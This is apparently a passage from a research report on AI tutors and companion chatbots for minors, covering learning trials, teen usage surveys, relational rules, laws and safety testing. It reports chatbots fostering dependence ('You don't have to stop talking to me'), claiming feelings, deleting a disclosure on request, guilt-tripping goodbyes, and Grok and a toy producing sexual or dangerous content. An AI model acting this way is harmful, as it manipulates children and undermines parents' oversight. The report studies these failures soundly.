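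The students' most common message to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?" GPT-4 answered correctly only about half the time, but its mistakes do not seem to explain the poor exam results, because scores did not fall significantly further on topics where its reasoning failed more often. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. Today's chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which makes copying from them more tempting.

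Students also misjudged what they had learned. Those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hints thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had. A tutor that lets students decide when they have understood something relies on a judgement these students got wrong.

The experiment covered one school, and the exam came straight after the practice. A teacher and another member of staff stopped students from opening other websites, but at home a student who dislikes the hints can ask another chatbot.

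Many students seem to get answers from chatbots instead of working problems out themselves. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of data from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to copy. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school, and didn't change in grade 5. The gap disappeared in supervised tests, so students probably hadn't just become faster at word problems.

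College students also remembered less. In supervised tests, their odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60 of 100 students would once have solved a problem, about 53 would now. The true fall in odds could be from 2% to 44%, and the researchers inferred AI use from timing without observing it. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. School pupils spent less time on word problems, but the study did not test whether they learned less.

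### Trials of AI tutors since 2025

Several newer trials have found that students learn from AI tutors, especially when the setting ensures that the tutoring happens. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools. When a wrong answer on Eedi's maths platform revealed a misconception, a chat with a tutor opened. In some sessions, an AI model drafted the messages and expert tutors checked each one before sending it, approving 76% with almost no changes. Students in these sessions then solved 66.2% of problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for students who had human tutors alone.

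That is a good result for the model's explanations. But a person vetted every message, and the students may have been more willing to answer because they believed they were chatting with a person.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes smaller trials in which Medly, a commercial product, improved students' long written answers in GCSE science (English pupils take GCSEs at about 16) compared with their usual revision. Medly paid for the evaluation, some students dropped out, and the follow-up was short. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it. In a later session, their advantage was 3.9 points, which could have been due to chance. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for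 them.

Results are less impressive when schools only make a tutor available. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints and asks questions without supplying the answer. Students in other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included practice software without a chatbot.

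The programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and by 0.14 for students who took part all year. Good human tutoring raises them by about 0.3, but it often costs thousands of dollars a year per student, compared with about $15 for this programme.

Students gained about as much as they do from Khan Academy without AI, and their messages suggest why. Although 96% tried Khanmigo, the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Chalkbeat, an education news site, reported that many students went off topic or pressed Khanmigo for the answer.

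Children also made little use of an AI reading tutor in a Stanford trial in primary schools, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). The maker recommended at least 30 minutes a week, but children working alone averaged about two minutes in one district and five in the other. Adding a human helper raised this to three and ten minutes, but reading scores did not differ meaningfully between the two groups. The trial compared two ways of using the tutor, so it can't show whether enough use would have helped.

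Giving a whole school access to a tutor therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from it, even if its answers are excellent. *Exploring the Applications of Generative AI in High School STEM Education* (2025), a small study, found that students in an advanced physics course who used generative AI improved less than those who used a search engine. In the ordinary physics course, the differences between groups could have been due to chance.

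### One equation, three tutors

Suppose Lena asks the tutor for the answer to a homework equation, 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1. The answer is x = 5, but Lena often loses minus signs. If she writes −6 instead of +6 when she multiplies out the bracket, she gets x = −1. The table shows three ways to handle her request.

| | Answer on request | Hints with an exit | Attempt first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | x = 5, with all the steps | A question about multiplying out the bracket, and a button that shows the solution | A request for her first line, even if she isn't sure of it |
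| If she writes −6 | She may never write anything | A hint about the sign, with the button still there | A hint asking what −2 times −3 makes |
| If she stays stuck | She already has the answer | She can press the button at any time | A worked example with other numbers, then the full solution |
| Before she moves on | Nothing | A quiz, if she asks for one | A new equation, 7 − 3(x − 2) = 4, without help |

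The experiment in Turkey is a good reason to reject the first design. None of the trials compares the other two, so the choice between them rests on less direct evidence. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated meta-analysis of generative AI in maths, lists other features that might change the results, such as how much freedom the learner has and whether the AI adds to lessons or replaces them.

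Asking for an attempt gives the tutor something specific to work on. Without Lena's first line, it can explain brackets in general, but it can't tell that she understands them and loses the sign. Asking also reaches students who would never seek help. Most of the Tennessee students didn't ask for help after a mistake. In January 2026 Khan Academy set Khanmigo's window to open by default, but students wrote to it no more often. A tutor probably has to respond when a student makes a mistake, without waiting to be asked.

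The tutor should ask only a little of the student, because a student who doesn't know where to begin can't write a first line. It could show her two possible first lines and ask which is right. It should give her the full solution in the end, because by then she has tried the problem and can see where her own working went wrong. If the tutor never showed her the solution, she would go to a chatbot that does.

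Knowledge checks have some support from a larger experiment described by FutureEd, an American education think tank. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised fractions for 50 minutes on software with or without an AI tutor. Half of each group had to get three questions in a row right after a mistake before moving on. A week later, students who had both the tutor and this rule had learned slightly more. Oreopoulos and Low call the AI tutor's effect on the later test small and imprecise, so designers should not expect much from one session. But the rule makes students show that they can solve problems without the help, an ability that the ordinary chatbot in Turkey damaged.

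Which problem the tutor gives next may matter too. The Hechinger Report describes a five-month online Python course in which students who got a personalised sequence of problems did better in the final exam than those who got a fixed one. The tutor's inventor equated the gain with 6 to 9 months of schooling but acknowledged that the conversion was imperfect. For Lena, a personalised sequence would mean more problems with a minus sign in front of brackets and fewer equations that she can already solve.

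Attempts and checks help only if the tutor's explanations are correct. In Turkey, the instructions for the hint-giving tutor included the solutions. A company with a fixed set of exercises can do the same, but a general chatbot has to deal with whatever worksheet a student photographs. Torney and Radesky note that one of OpenAI's own example visualisations for teens misrepresented the ideal gas law, an error that a student still learning the law is unlikely to notice.

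### Study Mode and the answer button

ChatGPT's Study Mode resembles the design with hints and an exit. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, it may ask students what they already know, where they got stuck and what step they would try next. It can also quiz them, and it sometimes gives a direct answer. During Study Hours, new chats start in this mode.

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. Testers submitted 40 assignments from each of two accounts, asking for help with either a set of eighth-grade problems on Pythagoras' theorem or a high-school history writing task. After the launch, ChatGPT often responded with a pop-up asking how the student wanted to proceed, and one option was "Show me the answer".

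| Account and setting | What appeared | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Age 13, in Study Hours set by a linked parent | "Show me the answer" in 43% of responses | That option could complete the assignment |
| Age 17, no linked parent, in Study Mode | "Show me the answer" in 90% of responses | That option could complete the assignment |
| Both, with Study Mode off | A homework reminder in 91% of runs | ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments |

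The first two accounts differed in age, in whether a parent was linked and in how Study Mode came on, so the gap between 43% and 90% can't be attributed to any one of these differences. ChatGPT usually taught the material when testers didn't choose to get the answer. Even when they did, it occasionally declined to write the whole assignment.

The reminder looks like the weakest of these features. ChatGPT completed about 80% of the same assignments before the launch and a larger share after OpenAI added a feature meant to discourage shortcuts. A change in the model could explain the rise, but the reminder did not prevent it. Testers could also get out of Study Hours set by a parent, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

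These results show how easily a student who wants the answer can get it, but not how many students do, because the testers always asked ChatGPT to complete the work. OpenAI could count how often teens press the button and how many of them try the problem first.

According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it deliberately lets students leave Study Mode during Study Hours. OpenAI says it chose a flexible default over a hard parental lock after consulting education experts and teens, and it describes the pop-up as giving teens agency over how they learn. There is a reasonable case for this, since a student who has finished an equation needs the answer to check her work, and one who feels trapped may switch to a chatbot that doesn't teach at all. OpenAI's launch announcement also quotes a maths teacher who points out that some students have nobody at home to help with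 homework.

Torney and Radesky object that the tools sometimes leave it to developing learners to choose between an answer and a lesson. Students in Turkey misjudged how much the chatbot had taught them, which supports this objection. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to remove the button whenever Study Mode is on and to enforce the hours that parents set.

The disagreement depends partly on what a teen would do without the button. Removing it would help her learn if she then worked through the problem, but not if she opened another chatbot. OpenAI could find out by removing the button for a random half of teen accounts and giving both halves a short test without help a week later.

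An answer button that appears only after an attempt would still let students check their work. Parents should also be able to choose a stricter version. OpenAI already lets administrators of some school and university ChatGPT Edu workspaces require Study Mode and remove the option to switch it off in ordinary chats. A parent of a 13-year-old has as good a reason to want that as a school does, but a 17-year-old preparing for university needs practice in choosing for herself. If OpenAI keeps the flexible version, the Study Hours screen should tell parents that their child can leave Study Mode.

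### What parents and teachers need to see

Parents who can't tell whether a child worked through the equations or copied them are likely to check more, and research on homework suggests that the kind of checking matters. Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson pooled this research in 2008. Training parents to help led younger children to finish more homework and have fewer problems with it. In surveys, parents' help went with better results in primary and high school but worse results in middle school and in maths. The worse results may be because parents step in when a child is struggling.

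In a 2014 study, Hanna Dumont and colleagues followed about 2,800 German students from grade 5 to grade 7. Students whose parents were controlling about homework in grade 5 read less well two years later, and weak readers in grade 5 had more controlling parents later. Students whose parents listened and helped when asked tended to have better outcomes. Parental control and low marks therefore seem to reinforce each other, and a learning report could make this worse if it only gives parents a reason to be angry.

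Parents and teachers need to know what the student attempted, how much help she had and what she still doesn't understand. A three-line weekly report on Lena's equations could cover this.

| | Example | How her father could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 14 equations on three evenings | He needn't ask whether she has done any work |
| Help given | Five solved alone, seven after hints, two from the full solution | He can see that the hints are doing a lot of the work |
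| Not yet understood | One right out of four without help when a minus sign stands before the bracket | He can ask her to show him how she checks an answer |

The most important number to report to parents is a student's score without help. In Turkey, students with the hint-giving tutor scored about 65% in practice and 32% on their own. Parents who were given only the practice score would have seen a number about twice what their children earned alone. Time is no better a measure, because a student who copies quickly and a student who has mastered the topic may both finish in ten minutes.

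School products already collect much of this. In the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy used each student's scores on a standard test to choose exercises at the right level, and teachers could follow progress on a dashboard and adjust the level. The platform recorded minutes of practice, skills attempted and mastered, and the number of chats with Khanmigo. Parents can also read the chats, but researchers had to match the messages with the mistakes to find that students rarely asked for help after getting something wrong. A teacher would find that pattern more useful than the number of chats.

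*An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* recommends that teachers read pupils' chat logs to see how they reason, then plan lessons accordingly. A teacher can do this for six pupils in a remedial session, but a teacher with 120 needs the software to sort mistakes by type and show a few examples of each.

ChatGPT doesn't send linked parents a report like this, so Lena's father can't tell whether she solved the equation or pressed the button. The three lines above include nothing she wrote, so OpenAI could send them to him, as long as Lena can see them too.

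A report should also show when a student hasn't used the tutor. In the Stanford trial, children who were already doing well were more likely to log on. A dashboard that lists only active students would leave out many of the students who most need a teacher's help.

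## Designing a companion, or withholding one

A tutor succeeds when the student no longer needs it, but the maker of an AI companion usually earns more the longer users keep coming back. Companies have to decide whether to offer minors a companion and, if so, how to keep it from replacing people. Makers of general assistants face the same choice, because teens confide in those too.

### How many teens use AI as a companion

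Estimates for American teens range from 12% to 72%. The highest comes from a 2025 survey reported in Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, surveyed 1,030 high-school students that year. For *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues asked 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 whether they had sought a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The table also includes two surveys from earlier sections.

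| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Teens who had ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Teens who had used one for friendship, emotional support or romance | 33% |
| CDT, 2025 | Students who had used AI for companionship, or knew someone who had | 42% |
| CDT, 2025 | Students who had had a romantic relationship with AI, or knew someone who had | Nearly 20% |
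| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | People aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
| McClain and colleagues (Pew), autumn 2025 | Teens who had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | AI users aged 9 to 17 who discussed feelings or personal problems | 37% |

The figures differ mostly because the survey questions differed. The 72% includes teens who had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant to chat casually or practise a conversation, even once. The 37% is a share of minors who use AI, and would be about 32% of everyone surveyed. McBain's 19% includes young adults, who asked for advice most often. About 16% of respondents under 18 had done so, close to Pew's figure.

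CDT's wording inflates its numbers most. If 3% of students have had a romantic relationship with AI, and each student would know if any of six friends had, then 19% of students (1 − 0.97⁷) would have had one or know a friend who had. The headline of Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) continues "or knows someone who has", and those words could account for most of the figure.

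Teens may also under-report what embarrasses them. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by analysing what 3,363 young Americans typed into chatbot apps from January to September 2025. The study covered 42,355 app-days, each containing everything one child typed into one app on one day. Children used AI as a tool on 62% of app-days, for sexual role-play on 15%, for romantic role-play on 8% and as a friend on 6%. Violence came up on 15%. Sexual role-play, romantic role-play and violence were relatively more common among younger users.

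These figures are shares of days, so a few heavy users strongly affect them. The typical child contributed four app-days and the most active one 364. All the families had installed a monitoring app sold by Aura, which employs several of the researchers, and such parents may already have been worried. The study is therefore good evidence that sexual role-play with chatbots is an established use among some minors, but it does not reliably show how many do it.

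Users also spend more time on dedicated companions. According to Sherwood News, Character.AI's younger users visited 26 times a month for about 18 minutes per visit, while ChatGPT users visited 13 times for about 6 minutes. That is nearly eight hours a month, compared with a little over one.

### Comfort, dependence and loneliness

Teenagers describe both benefits and harm from chatbots, sometimes in the same post. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts that software classified as probably written by teenagers. One user tried out different pronouns with a chatbot before using them with people. Another practised romantic conversations and then confessed their feelings to a crush. Others gave up sleep, schoolwork and friends. One woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. Another felt guilty about pursuing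 someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing that the chatbot wasn't real.

The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the collection can't show how common these experiences are. But it does show that the features that comfort people, such as constant availability and memory, can also lead to dependence.

In McBain's survey, 92% of young people who asked chatbots for mental health advice called it helpful, though only 25% called it very helpful. McBain and colleagues warn that chatbots' tendency to flatter may explain some of these ratings. For example, a teenager may feel better after a chatbot agrees that her friend was unfair, but she may have needed to hear the friend's side.

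Evidence on loneliness is mixed. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. Lonely children may just have more reason to discuss these things with AI. A quarter of those who had done so sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

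The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a randomised trial that followed chatbot users for several weeks. Some got short-term relief, while heavy or emotionally expressive users tended to become lonelier and more reliant on the chatbot. But the participants were adults, and the researchers did not assign how much each person chatted, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Nobody has run a comparable trial with minors, and an ethics board would be right to hesitate over one that gave lonely 14-year-olds a companion.

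The most serious accounts come from lawsuits. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters, took his own life, and the case has since settled. Another family is suing OpenAI over the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. According to 404 Media, Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI because characters claimed to be licensed medical professionals. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, and suicide rarely has a single cause. But the families' cases show that a chatbot can become a suicidal teenager's main confidant without an adult knowing how serious the situation has become.

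There is therefore strong evidence that companions have badly harmed some minors, but weak evidence on how many, or on whether the average user is better or worse off.

### Why parents reach this use least

In McBain's survey, 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Parents who don't know about this use can't discuss it with their child, limit it or take part in it.

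Parents who do check the chats may see nothing wrong, as Berkane's Reddit study found, because venting looks like any other chat. A companion is also mostly a relationship, in which each message may be harmless. Suppose Lena signs off with "Night, talk tomorrow?" and the chatbot replies "Can't wait." A filter wouldn't block that, and her father would hardly notice it. If there is a problem, it is that Lena has done this sixty nights in a row and has stopped messaging Sofia. Berkane and colleagues note that content filters and age gates can't detect this kind of reliance.

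Household time limits miss it too. The company can see all sixty nights and decide what the chatbot says on each, so rules for the chatbot's own behaviour matter more for a companion than for a tutor.

### Rules for how a chatbot relates to a child

OpenAI's instructions for users under 18 contain most of the rules that critics of companions ask for. They bar ChatGPT from romantic talk, from fostering a teen's emotional reliance on it, and from suggesting that it is conscious or can feel. It should not help a minor hide symptoms from a trusted caregiver or be the first to call itself a teen's friend. It should steer teens towards family, friends and local professionals.

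Common Sense Media tested relational behaviour by sending the same 168 prompts from each of two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old and the other to a 17-year-old, both before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. This produced 672 replies.

| Rule | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|
| No romance | Refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, but answered lines such as "Are you cheating on me?" as a partner would |
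| No claim of feelings | Named a favourite colour, and described fears and wishes in the first person, sometimes with a disclaimer |
| No encouragement of secrecy | Deleted a disclosure from memory when a tester asked it to tell nobody, in a separate set of mental health prompts |
| Regular statements that it is an AI | Often said so when asked, but not always otherwise |
| Sending the child back to people | Reliably suggested an adult when another person was the danger, but rarely when the attachment was to ChatGPT |

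The refusals held in both rounds, so a company can enforce a rule against explicit romance. The exception shows how such a rule can miss implicit romance. A filter can detect "I want to kiss you" from its words, but a question about cheating is romantic only because it treats the chatbot as a partner.

Friend-like talk changed very little after the launch, and some replies were nearly word for word the same. When a tester mentioned that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." It agreed to a request to talk all night and added a note about sleep. When a tester confessed a crush, it declined romance and offered to keep chatting as friends.

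Some of these failures matter more than others. The reply about friends is the serious one, because the chatbot argued for carrying on after someone who knew the teen had noticed a problem. A favourite colour is trivial on its own, and "I'm glad you told me", which the institute also criticises, is what a school nurse would say. A chatbot without any warm phrases might put off a frightened child. The institute doesn't say how many of the 672 replies broke a rule.

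If Lena reported the same complaint from Sofia, a chatbot that followed the rules could answer: "Sofia may have noticed something. I'm software, so I won't miss you if you're here less. Is there anything you've told me that you'd like to tell her?" Nobody has tested whether replies like this lead teens back to their friends.

Regular reminders that a chatbot is an AI have the weakest support of the five rules. In the posts Namvarpour studied, users who knew the companion was artificial still felt guilt, obligation and grief. Companies should remind children anyway, since a child shouldn't have to guess, but they can't count on reminders to prevent attachment.

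A sixth rule should be that a companion lets the user leave. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) describes research by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who analysed 1,200 goodbyes on the six most-downloaded companion apps. In 37% of cases the reply used guilt, fear of missing out or a similar tactic. At that rate, a teenager who said goodnight once a day would get such a reply two or three times a week. A follow-up study found that these replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This harm is easy for a company to measure and remove, unlike most in this field.

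### Grok and talking toys

Other products are much less strict than ChatGPT. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, with teen test accounts. Grok didn't identify the users as minors, and its companion characters engaged in erotic role-play with game-like mechanics. Its Kids Mode, which a parent might reasonably trust, still produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit romance, so the difference probably comes more from the companies' choices than from the limits of the technology.

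Toys bring the same software to children too young to type. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested chatbot-powered toys. Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail, and its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. OpenAI then cut off the manufacturer's access. The test covered only a handful of toys, so its results may not hold for the whole market. But parents can't skim a spoken conversation, and a four-year-old barely understands what a machine is. The case for companion toys is weaker than the case for any other product discussed here, because nothing suggests they offer a benefit that a parent or an ordinary teddy bear couldn't provide.

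### What happened when Character.AI withdrew

Character.AI is the best-known case of a company that gave up on making open-ended chat safe for minors. After trying parental controls and stricter filters, it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks (Fortune, 2025). The decision followed lawsuits and questions from regulators.

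Instead of chatting, teens could make videos and streams or play Stories, which TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes as visual tales in which the user chooses how the plot develops. Stories still let teens take part in inventing fiction, but don't give them a character to confide in.

The company took some care in preparing for the ban. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reports that it consulted teenagers through the non-profit ConnectSafely, gave users time to download their chats, and worked with two organisations that help people in distress find support. Mental health professionals still warned that suddenly losing access could be stressful for dependent users. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' collection wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health until an age limit shut them out. Researchers writing in The Week's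 *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) regret that the ban also ended a lot of playful and creative experimentation.

Nobody has published figures on what the excluded teens did next. Presumably some stopped, some moved to general assistants, and some gave a false age, which Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) describe as easy in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*. The Bureau's reporters found Reddit threads full of teenagers asking for alternatives, and small developers recruiting there. One developer, whose core users were "16 to 25, give or take", said he was trying to capitalise on the departures.

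The alternatives were worse in most ways that matter. Many required only a ticked box as proof of age. Popular characters included one looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Seewa AI told users that their chats were encrypted, but its developer could read them all, and he had built a system that sent emails with lines like "I miss you" to people who stopped replying. Seewa had fewer than 400 users, though, compared with more than 20 million on Character.AI at its height. Some excluded teens did move to other apps, but reporting of this kind can't show whether a tenth of them did or most of them.

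The withdrawal also left years of old conversations on the company's servers. Character.AI is now bankrupt (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). In November, state attorneys general tried to stop it from auctioning users' chat histories, which they say include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories*). A company's next owner may not keep its privacy promises to children, which is a strong reason to delete minors' companion chats after a short time.

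### A ban, limits by age, or a parent's choice

Common Sense Media opposes AI companions for anyone under 18. Its researcher Michael Robb explains in a presentation that the products claim feelings they don't have, are designed to create attachment, and have age gates that testers easily got round. The best argument for a ban is that teenagers learn to handle disagreement and disappointment by going through them with people who have moods and limits of their own, and a companion that is never tired or hurt offers no such practice. A ban also protects children whose parents know nothing about the product.

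Opponents answer that a ban takes comfort away from teens who have little else and sends some of them to places like Seewa. A ban also doesn't stop teens from confiding in ChatGPT unless it covers general assistants, in which case they lose homework help too. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain, a tech-justice lawyer whose organisation represented Garcia, adds that an age limit doesn't change the incentive to build manipulative products, and that adults are susceptible too.

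That last point favours regulating features instead of users. Limits could vary by age, so that a 13-year-old might get stories with an ending and a 16-year-old might get characters with a memory, while no minor would get romance or a guilt-tripping goodbye. Some teenagers in Namvarpour's collection asked for roughly this, wanting sensible limits and no sexual material, but not complete removal. This approach would keep what they value and give them access to more features as they grow up.

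The weakness of graduated limits is in their execution. Character.AI tried something similar and gave up, and ChatGPT kept talking like a friend after a written rule prohibited it. Testers could detect no difference between ChatGPT's replies to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. A company would have to show that it can enforce one limit before anyone could rely on it to enforce a graduated series.

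Ambrose prefers to leave the choice to parents. She considers it a mistake for policymakers to ban chatbots for all minors or regulate time limits, and thinks the response to one-sided emotional attachments should start at home. Children also differ from one another. One parent in Berkane's study described an autistic child who sustained a conversation with an AI, and a law written for the average teenager would take that opportunity away.

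This argument works for voice or image generation, where parents can see what they are deciding about, but it works badly for companions. Only 18% of parents in Pew's survey accepted teens using chatbots for emotional support, but many didn't know whether their own teen used chatbots. The teens most likely to depend on a companion may also be those with the least attentive parents.

On present evidence, the safest course for a company is to withhold romance and open-ended companions from all minors, keep bounded fiction, and hold its general assistant to the relational rules above. Parents could still turn on a companion for a specific purpose under adult supervision, such as the autistic child's practice. This advice rests more on caution than on measured harm, and a company would have a good case for an exception if it showed that its companion helps teenagers reconnect with their friends.

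### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have mostly placed duties on providers. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include general assistants. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for handling talk of suicide. They have further duties to users they know are minors, so a company that never learns a minor's age has fewer duties to that minor. People harmed by a violation can sue.

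New York requires operators to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users of all ages that the companion isn't human. A later California law covers privacy. According to Common Sense Media, it will require companies to turn off settings such as memory and personalised advertising for teens, who should not be able to turn them back on alone, even after unlinking a parent.

Federal law covers companions less fully. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which predates chatbots, requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. Two bills reflect the opposing positions above. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would give parents controls. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would ban companions for minors. In August 2026 Ambrose counted nearly 100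 state bills on chatbots.

| Measure | Main requirements | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Suicide protocol; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and steps against sexually explicit content | Provider |
| New York, companion law | Suicide protocol; notice at the start and every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Provider |
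| US, children's privacy act | Consent before collecting data from under-13s | Parent |
| US, CHATBOT Act (bill) | Controls over time, privacy settings, rewards and notifications | Parent |
| US, GUARD Act (bill) | No companions for minors; age checks | Provider |
| Australia, online safety codes, from March 2026 | Age checks and limits to keep sexual and self-harm content in chatbots from minors | Provider |
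| EU, AI Act | No exploiting vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm; telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Duties on illegal and harmful content, which cover only some companion chatbots | Provider |
| China, draft measures of December 2025 | A guardian's consent and controls for minors' emotional companions; a reminder after two hours; no obstructing a user who wants to leave | Both |

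The legal gap is clearest in Britain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the Bureau that Parliament didn't write the Online Safety Act with AI systems in mind. As a result, it said, the Act may cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm, but a chatbot that is manipulative or addictive by design breaks no law. In June 2026 the government was considering age limits for chatbots and curbs on addictive design. The European Parliament has called for a minimum age of 16 for companions, or 13 with a parent's consent, but its resolution isn't binding.

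The measures differ in how much evidence supports them. The case for rules against sexual content is strongest, because Maheux's keystroke data show that minors engage in sexual role-play with chatbots, and ChatGPT's refusals show that a provider can prevent it. De Freitas's experiments support China's proposal on users leaving conversations, but they were done with adults. Few other lawmakers have taken up a similar rule.

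Little evidence supports the three-hour reminder. A typical session among Character.AI's younger users lasted 18 minutes, far too short to trigger one, and knowing that a companion was artificial didn't stop the teenagers in Namvarpour's study from grieving for it. A reminder based on total weekly use would at least reach heavy users. Suicide protocols are easier to defend, but it is easier for the law to require a company to have a protocol than to ensure that the replies are good.

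Measures that depend on parents have the weakest record because few families link accounts. China's draft would partly avoid this problem by requiring parental consent before a minor can use an emotional companion, so a child would stay protected if the parent did nothing. The rule would still depend on the provider knowing who is a minor.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a broader approach, a legal duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Such a duty could cover the sixty ordinary goodnights, which no list of forbidden content does. But nobody would know exactly what the duty required until courts had decided some cases, and the children in those cases would already have been harmed.

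## Testing whether the safeguards work

Any duty to protect minors depends on someone checking whether the protection works. For the ten o'clock cut-off on Lena's chatbot, that means checking whether the app closes at ten and stays closed, whether parents like Lena's father switch the cut-off on and leave it on, and whether Lena sleeps longer. Even a cut-off that never fails won't give her more sleep if she opens another app at 10:01.

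### Measures and results that count as failure

| Question | Measure | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it function? | Time from an explicit disclosure to the parent's alert | More than one alert in ten misses OpenAI's one-hour target |
| Does it function? | Staged crises that produce no alert | More than 5% |
| Do families use it? | Teen accounts with a parent link that has lasted 90 days | Under half, if the safeguard needs the link |
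| Do families use it? | Linked parents who have ever opened or changed a setting | Under half, if the setting is off by default |
| Are children better off? | Marks on a test taken without the tutor | No higher than after ordinary homework |
| Are children better off? | Hours of sleep | No increase, even if the app closes on time |
| Are children better off? | Symptoms of problematic use | No fall, even if minutes fall |
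| Are children better off? | Children who told a parent about their last serious worry | Fewer than in families without the feature |

Most of these thresholds are judgements, and a company could justify different ones if it chose them before seeing the results. The 5% limit matches the 95% pass mark that Common Sense Media sets for severe harms. ChatGPT for Teens fell below that mark on three of the five harms in this group. Companies have the least reason to measure the outcome in the last row, because a fall in confiding would be evidence against offering the reports that many parents ask for.

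A test also needs enough staged crises, because a system that misses 5% of them would still catch 20 in a row about a third of the time. Testers need 59 without a miss before they can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 5%. They should also change settings while a chat is open, since OpenAI cautions that some changes to parental controls apply only to new conversations, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

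Staged crises don't measure how often the software misses crises among real teens. To estimate that, the company's reviewers would have to read conversations that the software did not flag. In the earlier example of a million linked teens, with 200 missed crises, reviewers who checked 10,000 unflagged teens at random would expect to find two. They would find more, and read fewer ordinary chats, by checking conversations that the software almost flagged.

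### Simulated children and machine judges

Scripted accounts, like those Common Sense Media used, are the best way to check a finished product because the tester knows what the "teen" typed and sees everything the parent receives. But they take a lot of staff time, and they can't show how often real teens write anything similar. Automated benchmarks can run far more conversations by having software play the child.

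KORA is an open-source benchmark built with help from child-safety experts and psychologists. It covers ages 7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. For each age band and each risk on its list, GPT-4o drafts short scenarios, which KORA then expands into full ones. One language model plays the child in a conversation with the chatbot under test, and another grades the conversation 0, 1 or 2.

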